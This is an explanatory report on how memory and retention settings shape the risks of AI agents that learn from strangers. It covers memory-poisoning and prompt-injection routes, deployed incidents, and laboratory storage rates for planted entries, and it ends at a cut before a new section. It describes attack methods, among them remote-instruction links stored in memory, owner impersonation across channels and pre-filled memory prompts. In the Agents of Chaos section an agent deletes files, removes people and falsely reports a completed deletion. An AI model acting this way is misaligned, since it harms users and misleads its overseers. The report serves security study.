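# How memory and retention settings affect the risks of AI agents that learn from public interactions

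## How an agent stores and reuses its public interactions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads incoming text, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools such as a search engine, a database or an account that can post. A public agent takes in messages or posts from people its operator does not know or control. Examples include a shop's support bot and an account that answers mentions on a social network. Some public agents store part of what strangers tell them and reuse it later. Developers can usually choose what such an agent keeps, for whom and for how long. These choices, called retention settings, affect how useful the agent becomes, how easily an outsider can steer it, and the privacy of the people who talk to it.

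Developers have mostly built stateless agents, which keep nothing once a session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a task, works through it, answers and resets. The reset makes safety fairly easy to reason about, because there is little to check beyond whether the current input is clean and the operator has authorised the current tool calls. Those checks are no longer enough once an earlier session can change what the agent does in the current one.

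### Weights, context, store and logs

A past interaction can go on influencing an agent from three places.

One place an agent can store what it learns from interactions is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. A conversation affects the weights only if a developer trains on it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with its Composer model. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through test suites and deploys it, as often as every five hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a similar research framework for personal agents, which uses the user's next reply or correction as the training signal. Most operators don't update the weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026),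 in *Learning on the Job*, list the drawbacks: updates require training infrastructure, new training may overwrite old skills, and each update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. Ding and colleagues add that developers can't delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a table.

The context is the text the model can read while it works, which consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. Anything in it can shape the next reply, and all of it is lost when the session ends. Context windows have grown a great deal, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even a large window does not amount to memory, because it improves recall within a session and carries nothing over to the next one.

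Persistent memory is a store outside the model's weights that an agent can read in later sessions. It may be a text file, a database or a search index, and each stored item is called a memory entry. The model itself need not change. In Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues build and test, the agent side holds no lasting state. Everything an agent learns goes to a server, where any agent connected to the same memory can find it, whichever user or model it is working with. It therefore matters who can write to the server and who can read from it.

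Log retention is separate from agent memory. An operator or model provider may keep conversation records for debugging or audits, and the agent may have no way to read them. Logs the agent can't read still hold people's words, but they don't affect its behaviour unless they are used for training. Cursor's recorded interactions become training data, so a record can reach the weights hours or months after the conversation. Lin and colleagues note that deleting a memory entry may also leave copies in raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes and audit records. A user who asks for deletion probably wants those copies deleted too.

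Turning memory off does not always produce a stateless agent either. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes state that outlasts a session even though nobody explicitly saved it, such as a tool that stays registered under a name or settings that one session writes and the next loads. Lin and colleagues also describe experiments in which some agents that had lost their memory interface passed goals to later agents through shared files. A developer who wants a stateless agent has to check the file system and the tool registry as well as the memory setting.

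### The memory loop

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, give a compact notation for persistent memory. They define a memory system as a triple (S, W, R):

- S is the persistent store.
- W : C → S is the write function. It takes the context C and turns it into an update to the store.
- R : Q → P(E) is the retrieval function. It takes a query Q and returns some subset of the stored entries E. (P(E) is the set of all such subsets.)

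The loop closes when the output of R enters the context of a new session, where it can influence the reply and W can write it back to the store in a new form. Entries can also change or disappear between writing and reading. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) puts a separate "evolution" step between the two, in which the system merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards entries of little use.

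This notation does not record who is speaking. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study one agent that serves many people, and they add the user u to both functions. The store after step t is W(S, u, x, y, a), where x is the user's message, y is the reply and a is any actions the agent took. When a later user u′ sends a message x′, the agent retrieves R(S, u′, x′). If R ignores u′, whatever one person leaves in S is available to everybody. An entry's scope is the set of users, channels or agents for which the system may recall it.

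An entry changes behaviour only if it passes three stages. W has to store it, R has to recall it, and the model has to act on it. The chance of all three is a product:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(recalled, given stored) × P(acted on, given recalled)

Researchers use similar names for success rates that cover different stages of an attack. In their review of attacks, Lin and colleagues cite one that succeeded 76.6% of the time once the planted entry had been recalled, but 35.6% of the time over all attempts. A reader who sees only the first figure would think the attack was about twice as effective as it was. The "retrieval success rate" of Dash and colleagues counts only cases where the hostile entry was already stored, and it requires the agent's later response to reflect that entry, so it combines recalling the entry with acting on it.

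How likely an agent is to recall a stored interaction depends heavily on its design. Some agents load their memory into the context at the start of every session, so recall is nearly automatic. Others retrieve memories only when the model runs a search.

Dash and colleagues sort memory entries into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about users or the world, such as a customer's preferred language or a shop's opening hours. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds step-by-step routines that the agent can load and follow. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces a different, widespread scheme to cognitive psychology. That scheme divides memory into working memory (roughly, the context), episodic memory of dated events, semantic memory of facts, and procedural memory of skills. Episodic memory corresponds loosely to experience memory,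 and semantic memory to factual memory.

The kinds of memory differ in how directly they affect the agent's actions. The model may weigh a fact against other evidence, whereas a procedure specifies its next step, which is why Dash and colleagues treat procedures as the more damaging target. The boundary is weaker in practice, because most stores hold all three kinds as text with different tags, and Ding and colleagues find little that enforces the difference while the agent runs. For example, a note that a customer likes quick checkout starts as a fact about that customer, but after enough repetitions the agent may treat it as permission to skip the confirmation step.

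### Four routes into the store

An agent's write policy is the rule for what it stores, and many agents use several such rules at once. Dash and colleagues identify four routes by which an entry reaches the store, which they distinguish by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

| Route | What sets it off | What determines the content | Example in a support bot |
|---|---|---|---|
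| Explicit instruction | A message tells the agent to remember something | The message itself | A customer asks the bot to note a delivery preference |
| Standing write policy | Any incoming content | The model's judgement of whether the content fits the policy | The bot notes a service outage that a customer mentions |
| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | A thread of 200 messages becomes a paragraph of notes |
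| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a recovered error or a user's correction | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The steps that settled a billing complaint become a saved routine |

When a message explicitly tells the agent to remember something, the agent stores it. Accepting such instructions only from authorized people would be safer but is hard to enforce, because a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably tell which of them a sentence came from.

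A standing write policy leaves more to the model's judgment, to a degree that depends on the wording. Some agents are instructed to save whatever seems relevant or important, which excludes almost nothing. Tablan and colleagues tested a much stricter policy. Their agent could not save anything during a conversation. Afterwards, it wrote one rule per task in the form "when this happens, do that", and it could include an explanation only if a tool result from the conversation supported it. If the agent knew only that a task had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

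Compaction means replacing a long history with a shorter summary, which the system may then store. It is an easily overlooked route for attack. The summary usually merges trusted and untrusted material without marking which is which, so the record of where a claim came from (its provenance) is lost. Lin and colleagues also describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's stored notes sometimes stated it more confidently than the user had. Compaction can lose information too. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it removed 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. A summary could therefore keep a stranger's claim but lose the operator's rule against relying on it.

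Some agents can turn experience into procedures, and they may also revise a procedure each time they use it. Dash and colleagues consider this revision particularly dangerous because it treats every step that ran without an error as a good step, so a harmful step that causes no error becomes more entrenched with use.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. The two overlap when, for example, a web page tells an agent to remember such content and the agent obeys. But poisoning can also happen without injection, when an agent's standing write policy leads it to store a false statement that reads like an ordinary fact. Filters that look for suspicious commands tend to miss these statements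 because they contain no instruction.

Injection and poisoning attacks also differ in timing. An injection must be in the context each time it works, whereas a poisoning attack needs only one successful write to memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, express this with an indicator U, which equals 1 if the attack achieves its goal during an interaction and 0 otherwise. In a delayed attack, U is 0 in interaction t, when the agent takes in the hostile content, and 1 in some later interaction t + k. The later request can be harmless and unrelated to the earlier one, so the person making it has no reason to be careful. A defence that inspects only the new material arriving during that request will miss the attack, because the agent has already stored the hostile content.

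### One hostile reply, four agents

Much of the research on memory poisoning concerns private assistants. In Dash and colleagues' study, the attacker can plant content in a web page or an email but cannot send messages as the user, and the study excludes stores that several users share. Neither limit applies to a public agent, because strangers are users who can message it directly, and many of them may be writing to the same store.

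The agent's replies are also public, so an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again. Public replies also expose other people's agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines how hostile content can travel between assistants inside the documents they produce, even when the assistants belong to different people, have private memories and have no channel between them. To keep spreading, the content must first survive in an assistant's persistent memory. A public reply that another agent reads and stores could spread hostile content in the same way as a shared document.

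Suppose a shop's agent answers public replies, and a stranger posts a false claim about where customers should send refund requests. If the agent treats it as true, the consequences depend almost entirely on the retention settings.

| Agent | What survives | Who can get a wrong answer | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, with a new session for each message | Nothing | The stranger, and anyone who reads that answer | The agent has answered |
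| Session memory only, with one session per thread | The claim, in the thread's context | Everyone who talks to the agent in that thread | The session ends |
| Separate store per user | An entry under the stranger's account | The stranger, in later sessions | Deletion or expiry |
| Single shared store | An entry open to every session | Any later customer whose question brings it up | Deletion or expiry, or longer if copies remain |

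(Expiry is automatic deletion after a set time.) The agent with only session memory is, strictly speaking, also stateless, since it keeps nothing once the session ends. But a long session, such as a thread that stays open for a month with hundreds of customers in it, works much like a small shared store while it lasts.

Even the first agent is vulnerable, because the stranger's post stays on the platform. If the agent rereads the thread before answering the next customer, the stranger's claim and the agent's own earlier mistake both return to its context. The platform then serves as the agent's memory, and the shop's retention settings do not control it.

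Giving each user a separate store limits the harm from a stranger's false claim, because the claim mostly affects what the agent later tells that stranger. The claim can still enter someone else's store. If the shop's owner asks the agent to go through the day's replies and report back, the stranger's claim may well end up in the owner's memory. Dash and colleagues test this arrangement, in which outside content enters the store that serves the agent's own user. The agent also has to keep users' entries separate when it reads from memory. Lin and colleagues describe a system that leaked entries between users because it searched one pooled index. Splitting the store fixed the leak, as did filtering entries by owner or checking the ownership of search results.

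A shared store can be the greater risk even when each attempt is much less likely to succeed, because one stored claim can affect many later sessions. As an invented example, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of storing the false claim, and each later session on refunds then has a 20% chance of recalling it and acting on it. If 1,000 such sessions take place before anybody notices, a single post misinforms customers in an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 sessions. An attack on the first agent that works half the time affects an average of only 0.5 sessions per post, and the stranger has to keep posting to affect more.

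Users who mean no harm can also cause errors for others. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user tells a database agent that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong count with no sign of the error. Across three datasets, harmless entries like this changed between 57% and 71% of later users' results. The researchers chose pairs of users who were likely to conflict, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary traffic.

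### What memory is for

Memory makes agents considerably better at their work, so many developers don't choose the first row of that table, even though it might be the cautious choice.

Tablan and colleagues tested whether stored lessons help an agent on 97 simulated banking-support tasks, each of which it attempted four times. The comparison agent could search all of the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. An agent that stored lessons after being told only whether it was right or wrong succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent. An agent that was also given the correct solution after each failure succeeded 2.6 times as often. Tablan and colleagues sell the memory system they tested, and the set-up favoured it because the tasks were repeated and the feedback was always accurate. Support bots do meet the same problems repeatedly, but the public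 gives less reliable feedback than a benchmark does.

A second set of experiments separates the benefit of remembering one user from the benefit of sharing across users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on personalised delivery, shopping and travel tasks. With the Qwen 3.6-27B model, average success was 7.0% without memory and 26.9% with memory of the user's own preferences. Adding reusable experience from other users, while keeping preferences private to each person, raised it to 29.1%. Letting the agent also see other users' preferences lowered it to 25.9%. An agent without memory was bound to do badly, because the tasks depend on knowing the user. Still, most of the gain came from remembering the user's own preferences, and sharing both experience and preferences across users did worse than that alone.

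Sharing memory across users can still be useful for a public agent. Hu and colleagues also found that it helps most when the user's own history contains little relevant information. Many people who write to a public agent are doing so for the first time, so a separate store for each user offers them almost nothing. The only memory that could help them comes from the agent's interactions with other customers.

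## Reports from deployed agents that took in public content

### Chatbots taught by their users

SimSimi, a chat program that the developer ISMaker created in 2002, lets users teach it responses that other users may then receive. In effect, anyone with the app can write to a single shared store. Thailand banned the app in 2012 after users had taught it profanity and criticism of leading politicians. In April 2018 it went offline in Brazil, where it was popular with children and people accused it of sending sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. Its developer called the suspension inevitable. Nobody had to trick SimSimi into storing this content, because it was designed to store what users taught it. The harm came from sharing those responses between users, which meant that a line one person typed as a joke could appear in a child's conversation.

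Tay is a better-known case but a much less clear one. Microsoft designed it to imitate the language of a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people it talked to, and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some racist or sexist. Microsoft deleted offensive tweets and then suspended the account. It blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and apologised on 25 March.

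It is unclear how much of Tay's offensive output was learned from users. Many of the offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let a user type a sentence and have Tay post it. A stateless agent could do the same. Other tweets did not come from this function. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay may have picked that up from other users during the day, but the answer could also have come from the text Microsoft built it on. In its apology, Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability or distinguish learned tweets from repeated ones. Ars Technica noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew whether "repeat after me" was itself built in or learned.

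Tay therefore shows how quickly strangers can manipulate a public bot, but it is weak evidence about retention. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second until Microsoft took it down again. This second episode is no more informative about retention, because the tweets may or may not have drawn on what users had taught Tay a week earlier.

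### A separate store for each user on Bluesky

The agent void, which posts on the social network Bluesky, has a more careful design. It runs on Letta, a platform for agents with persistent memory. *a digital entity named phi that roams bsky*, the code repository of another Bluesky agent, describes how void handles strangers. Each user has a separate block of notes. The software attaches the block to the agent's context when that user writes and detaches it after the agent has dealt with the message, so void cannot access notes about one person while talking to another. The agent can change a block only by calling a dedicated tool.

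The separation may not cover everything void keeps. *a digital person for bluesky*, a description of the agent from its own repository, also lists a searchable database of all its past conversations and an archive of observations and conclusions that it searches by meaning. A stranger's claim stored in either could reach someone else even if the per-user blocks worked perfectly. These documents explain void's design but do not show how it behaves when people try to manipulate it.

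### Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that appeared in November 2025. Users connect it to messaging apps, and it keeps its memory in text files that it can edit. Moltbook is a forum that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents can be members, and most of them are built on OpenClaw.

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined Moltbook. The user sent it a link to a file of instructions. The agent saved several files from Moltbook's site, registered an account, and added an item to its list of recurring tasks. If four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook, follow them, and write the time of the visit to memory.

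The agent stored a timestamp and a standing order to follow the instructions on a remote page, while the instructions themselves stayed on Moltbook's server. Willison pointed out that if the site's owner turned hostile, or somebody broke into the site, every subscribed agent would be exposed. This kind of memory entry is hard to audit because the agent's behaviour can change completely while the entry stays the same, and a filter that inspects the entry has only an address to check.

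*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unsecured and that the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Anyone who used the exposed backend could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and its operators reset every agent's credentials.

The agents also read a good deal of hostile material. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injection in 2.6% of content. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 44,411 posts from before 1 February, after checking that the model matched human labels on 92% of a sample. The model classed 73% of the posts as safe and 1.43% as malicious, which covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse. In the worst hour, on 31 January, 67% of posts were harmful to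 some degree. A single agent also produced a cluster of 4,535 near-identical posts, less than ten seconds apart. A write policy that stores whatever comes up often would be badly suited to such a feed.

Did the agents learn from what they read? Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs of it in the posts themselves. They converted each post to a vector that represents its meaning. When an agent commented on a post p, they compared the agent's next posts with the ones it had written before:

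Δ = (average similarity to p of the posts after the comment) − (average similarity to p of the posts before it)

Δ centred on zero, whereas it would tend to be positive if agents absorbed what they engaged with. It was much the same for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on. Upvotes also did not visibly move agents towards the subjects of their own popular posts or away from the subjects of their unpopular ones.

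This is good evidence that agents on Moltbook were not steadily reshaping one another, but much weaker evidence against memory poisoning. A planted entry that matters only when someone asks about refunds would not change the average subject of an agent's posts. The study also covered only public posts, so it would not show changes in an agent's work elsewhere, which its owner might have noticed.

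The security company Zenity ran the one large live test, described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Its researchers published posts on Moltbook that linked to a harmless page they controlled, and logged who visited. They first tested the posts on their own agents, and used several accounts to upvote the published posts. By then, agents on the platform checked in every 30 minutes by default. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 distinct internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The researchers treat the count as a lower bound because spam pushed each new post out of view within five to ten minutes.

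The test yields no success rate because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. It also did not measure stored content, since a stateless agent could read a post and follow its link in the same session. Memory mattered indirectly, because the recurring task kept bringing the agents back to the feed. Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish variations of its posts. Stored content would spread this way, but an agent can also copy a post it has only just read.

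### Strangers with access to an agent's files

The most detailed reports come from a laboratory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to private Discord servers. They then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The servers were closed to the public, but each agent took messages from people other than its owner and could rewrite its own memory files and operating instructions. Bau Lab, the university group that hosted the project, explains on its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the agents also kept daily notes and copied whatever seemed important into long-term memory.

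A researcher who did not own the agents got two of them to store new entries just by asking them to remember all their conversations. Each agent opened a file for the researcher and added to it after every exchange, and their owner received no notice. The same researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the owner's mail server stopped working. The attachments caused the failure, not the memory files, but the files would have kept growing as long as the researcher kept writing.

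A more serious case resembles Moltbook's recurring task. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a set of rules for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could edit the document at any time. After some edits and a reminder to consult the rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and, unprompted, gave the link to another agent. All three stages are visible here, since Ash stored the link once, recalled the document when reminded, and acted on text written after it had stored the link.

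In another case, the problem was too little memory. An attacker changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash refused the attacker in the channel where it had already turned them away, because it noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had none of the earlier history and accepted the name. On the attacker's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. A rule that stores less would not have helped, because Ash lacked a reliable record of whom to trust that was available in every channel.

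Ash also failed to delete personal information completely. It had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and demanded that Ash delete everything it held about the people involved. Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory and daily logs, and reported that the record was gone. But the conversation was still in the current session's context, and a second researcher caught Ash acknowledging that it knew the person who had complained. An operator who promises deletion also has to end the session, or at least clear its context. The published post was another copy, outside the memory files.

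The agents also resisted a number of attacks. One refused to broadcast hostile instructions to other agents, even when the researcher hid the instructions in an image or claimed special authority. Several people tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by exploiting the gap between channels. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such weaknesses exist and did not estimate how often attacks succeed. Developers can therefore use these cases to decide what to test for, but not to judge how likely each failure is in ordinary use.

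### Product recommendations planted in assistants

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to write to the memory of other people's assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its security researchers examined links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services.

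Some companies put a button or link on their web pages, usually one that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to store a favourable statement about the company for future conversations. Free tools generate these buttons, and the tools' makers market them as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers.

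These assistants are private, and they can be hard to protect because the request arrives as the user's own message. A rule that only the user may create memory entries would not block the request, and neither would a simple provenance record unless it distinguished text the user typed from text a link filled in.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the statement or how many later recommendations changed. It did demonstrate a site appearing among an assistant's saved memories, so storage is possible on at least one product. It also noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says it has added filters for known injection patterns to its own assistant, Copilot, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

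### MemoryTrap

Researchers at the networking company Cisco gave the name MemoryTrap to a way of compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. daily.dev's *Bad memories remain a threat to agentic AI systems*, a short summary of a Dark Reading article, reports that a script that runs when a developer installs a software package altered the agent's memory file. The package comes from a public source, but the script changes the file without involving the language model. This case falls outside the four routes described earlier, and even a very strict write policy would not stop it.

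Afterwards, in the example that Cisco published, the agent presented insecure ways of handling secret keys as good practice, with no warning, and offered to set up the files. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco said that a single poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task.

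Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer places user memories in the system prompt, the instructions a model gives the most authority. The change targets the last of the three stages. The file can still contain a hostile entry and the agent can still read it, but the model should be less likely to treat it as a rule. Cisco says this significantly reduces the risk it found. A Cisco researcher, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, called the change the right fix for that particular path and asked how many other tools still treat whatever they have stored as trustworthy.

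### How common are such attacks?

Microsoft considers the planting of recommendations already widespread. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, is less sure about memory poisoning in general. He thinks attackers do not yet use it broadly and that most demonstrations still come from researchers (quoted in O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 3 November 2026).

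The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The senders Microsoft identified were all real businesses promoting themselves, with no criminals or hackers among them, whereas Kasabji was describing what attackers do. Marketing departments may well be trying this routinely while criminals mostly stick to methods that already work. Microsoft and Kasabji may also be counting different things, since a link in an email shows only that somebody tried.

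The table sets out how far each report follows the content, and who supplied it.

| Case | Who supplied the content | Did the agent store it? | Did it affect later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSimi | Ordinary users | Yes | Yes |
| Tay | Ordinary users | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zenity Labs' test on Moltbook | Researchers | Not measured | Not measured; agents followed a link |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Researchers | Yes | Yes |
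| Recommendation poisoning | Businesses | In a demonstration only | Not measured |
| MemoryTrap | Researchers | Yes | Yes |

SimSimi is the only case here in which outsiders are confirmed to have stored content in an agent and visibly changed its later conversations, and its developer had built it to accept whatever users taught it. Among the newer agents, only researchers have been shown to change an agent's behaviour by adding an entry to its memory. Outsiders have tried, but none of their attempts has a confirmed result.

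That pattern could mean that successful attacks are rare, or that people seldom notice them. A user who gets a slightly biased recommendation has little reason to suspect a memory entry from a month ago. Some laboratory success rates are high, but they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, which covers an August 2026 warning from the security company Forcepoint, mentions an earlier paper on agents that handle health records. According to that paper, the best-known results came from idealised conditions, and researchers have done little to test such attacks in realistic deployments.

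From the evidence so far, commercial attempts to plant entries in assistants' memory seem common and hostile ones uncommon, but the success rate is unknown for both. The companies that run assistants hold the memory stores and could count the planted entries in a sample of them, which would be more informative than finding more suspicious links.

### Separating memory from other causes

Even where an agent clearly stored something, its later behaviour may have another explanation. On Moltbook, the obvious one is that a person told the agent what to do. Zenity Labs confirmed that an owner can dictate an OpenClaw agent's posts word for word or schedule them in advance.

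Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while people prompt their agents at irregular times. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. 15.3% of the agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced, which included the agents' invented religion and their manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

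The shutdown gave some support to Li's method. After the credentials reset, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the method can mistake a person who schedules promotional posts every four hours for an autonomous agent. It can also mistake an autonomous agent for a human if the agent's software is unreliable, and Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks in OpenClaw often failed to run. Li's other two indicators, the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, showed no association with timing. The percentages are rough estimates, though they would have to be very far off for most of the activity to have been autonomous.

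The laboratory cases have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. People initiated most of what the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did, and Ash consulted its editable rules after a person reminded it to. The link in Ash's memory made the attack possible, but it is hard to say how much Ash would have done without a person prompting it.

None of the incidents described above compares otherwise identical agents with and without memory, which would address this directly. The closest evidence is a field study from Columbia University, conducted on Moltbook after Meta bought the platform in March 2026. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They varied two settings across four of the agents, all on the same model. An agent either posted freely or had to check each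 action first, and it either kept its session logs or had its memory files wiped every session.

| | Full memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Posts freely | 8 communities, 89 words per message | 5 communities, 66 words per message |
| Checks each action first | 4 communities, 85 words per message | 11 communities, 93 words per message |

An agent with default settings took part in 8 communities, and its messages averaged 92 words. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no habits. The bottom row is consistent with that idea, but in the top row, where the agents posted freely, the one with memory visited more communities and wrote longer messages. Each cell has only one agent, so either difference could be due to chance.

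The study also did not measure whether strangers could influence the agents, since it recorded only style and choice of community. Agents in the condition without memory may still have had earlier text in their context after their memory files were wiped, because OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent between scheduled runs. They also had a partial record of what they had said before, because every agent checked for replies to its own posts at the start of each run.

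## Experiments that follow a planted memory into later sessions

The reports from deployed agents give almost no success rates. Laboratory experiments can measure them, because the researchers plant the memory entry themselves, open a new session, and check whether the entry is still there and whether the agent uses it.

### Why the stage rates multiply

Researchers measure storing, recalling and acting separately, partly because a failure at each step needs a different fix. An agent that stores too much needs stricter rules for what it writes to memory, while one that acts on whatever it recalls may need a different model or different instructions.

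Suppose researchers make N attempts. The agent stores the entry in A of them, recalls it in B of those A, and acts on it in C of those B. Then

(A / N) × (B / A) × (C / B) = C / N

and C / N is the end-to-end rate, the share of all attempts that changed the agent's behaviour. The terms cancel only if each rate counts just the attempts that passed the stage before. In one set of tests by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.4 stored 94 of 100 planted entries, the system later recalled 90 of those, and the model acted on 41 of those. The stage rates are 94%, 95.7% and 45.6%, and their product is 41%.

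Multiplying rates from separate experiments is riskier, because the stages affect one another. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks on four open-source memory systems. Tuning the hostile content for easier recall reduced the share that the systems stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems recalled 93.1% of the content that the researchers put directly into memory, but only 77.9% when the storing step had reworded it. Multiplying the two higher figures suggests that 55% of attempts get as far as recall, while multiplying the two lower figures suggests about 37%.

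*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents an attack called GhostWriter. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, agents stored about 98% of the entries it planted, and the entries later took effect about 60% of the time. News coverage tends to lead with the storage rate because it is usually the highest figure.

### False entries planted through a document

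In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published the fullest measurement of the three stages. In their experiment, a user asks an assistant to read a document, such as a news article, legal filing or source code, that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker aims to make the assistant store a false entry about the user, but cannot message the assistant, see its memory or take part in a later session.

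The researchers used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a planted entry. In 500 pairs the entry concerned the assistant's conversational behaviour, for example a brand the user supposedly prefers, a political opinion or an invented personal circumstance. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where an agent should upload the user's files. They ran every pair on six models under two arrangements. Either the model itself decides what to save, or a second language model, the memory manager, decides after the first has answered. The table gives the share of planted entries that were saved to memory.

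| Model | Behaviour, model writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Actions, model writes | Actions, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

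Storage was lower in every row with a separate manager, and for Sonnet's behaviour entries it was lower by a factor of almost five. But the manager read only the user's question and the model's answer, not the document, so a false claim could reach the store only if the model had first repeated it. A manager that also read incoming posts might lose much of this advantage. Storage also varied between managers. When the researchers replayed 420 conversations through five different ones, the share stored ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%.

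These rates come from a strong attack that Pulipaka and colleagues refined automatically over repeated rounds. They also tried a simpler method from earlier work. When each model wrote its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the simpler method's behaviour entries, Sonnet stored none, and DeepSeek stored 79.0%. A developer who tried only a few obvious attacks on an agent running GPT-5.5 could easily conclude that it was safe.

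When an attack failed at this stage, most models answered the user's question without mentioning the tampering. Sonnet was more likely to reject the planted request openly, which alerts the user to the attempt. Where it controlled its own memory and saved nothing, it did so in 41.9% of behaviour cases and 61.2% of action cases.

The researchers also tested three public chat products, each with 25 attacks that had already worked in the simulation. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 entries, and Kimi stored 22. Because the researchers picked successful attacks, these numbers don't estimate how often attacks work in general, but they make it unlikely that the high storage rates are just a product of the simulation.

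### Related and unrelated requests

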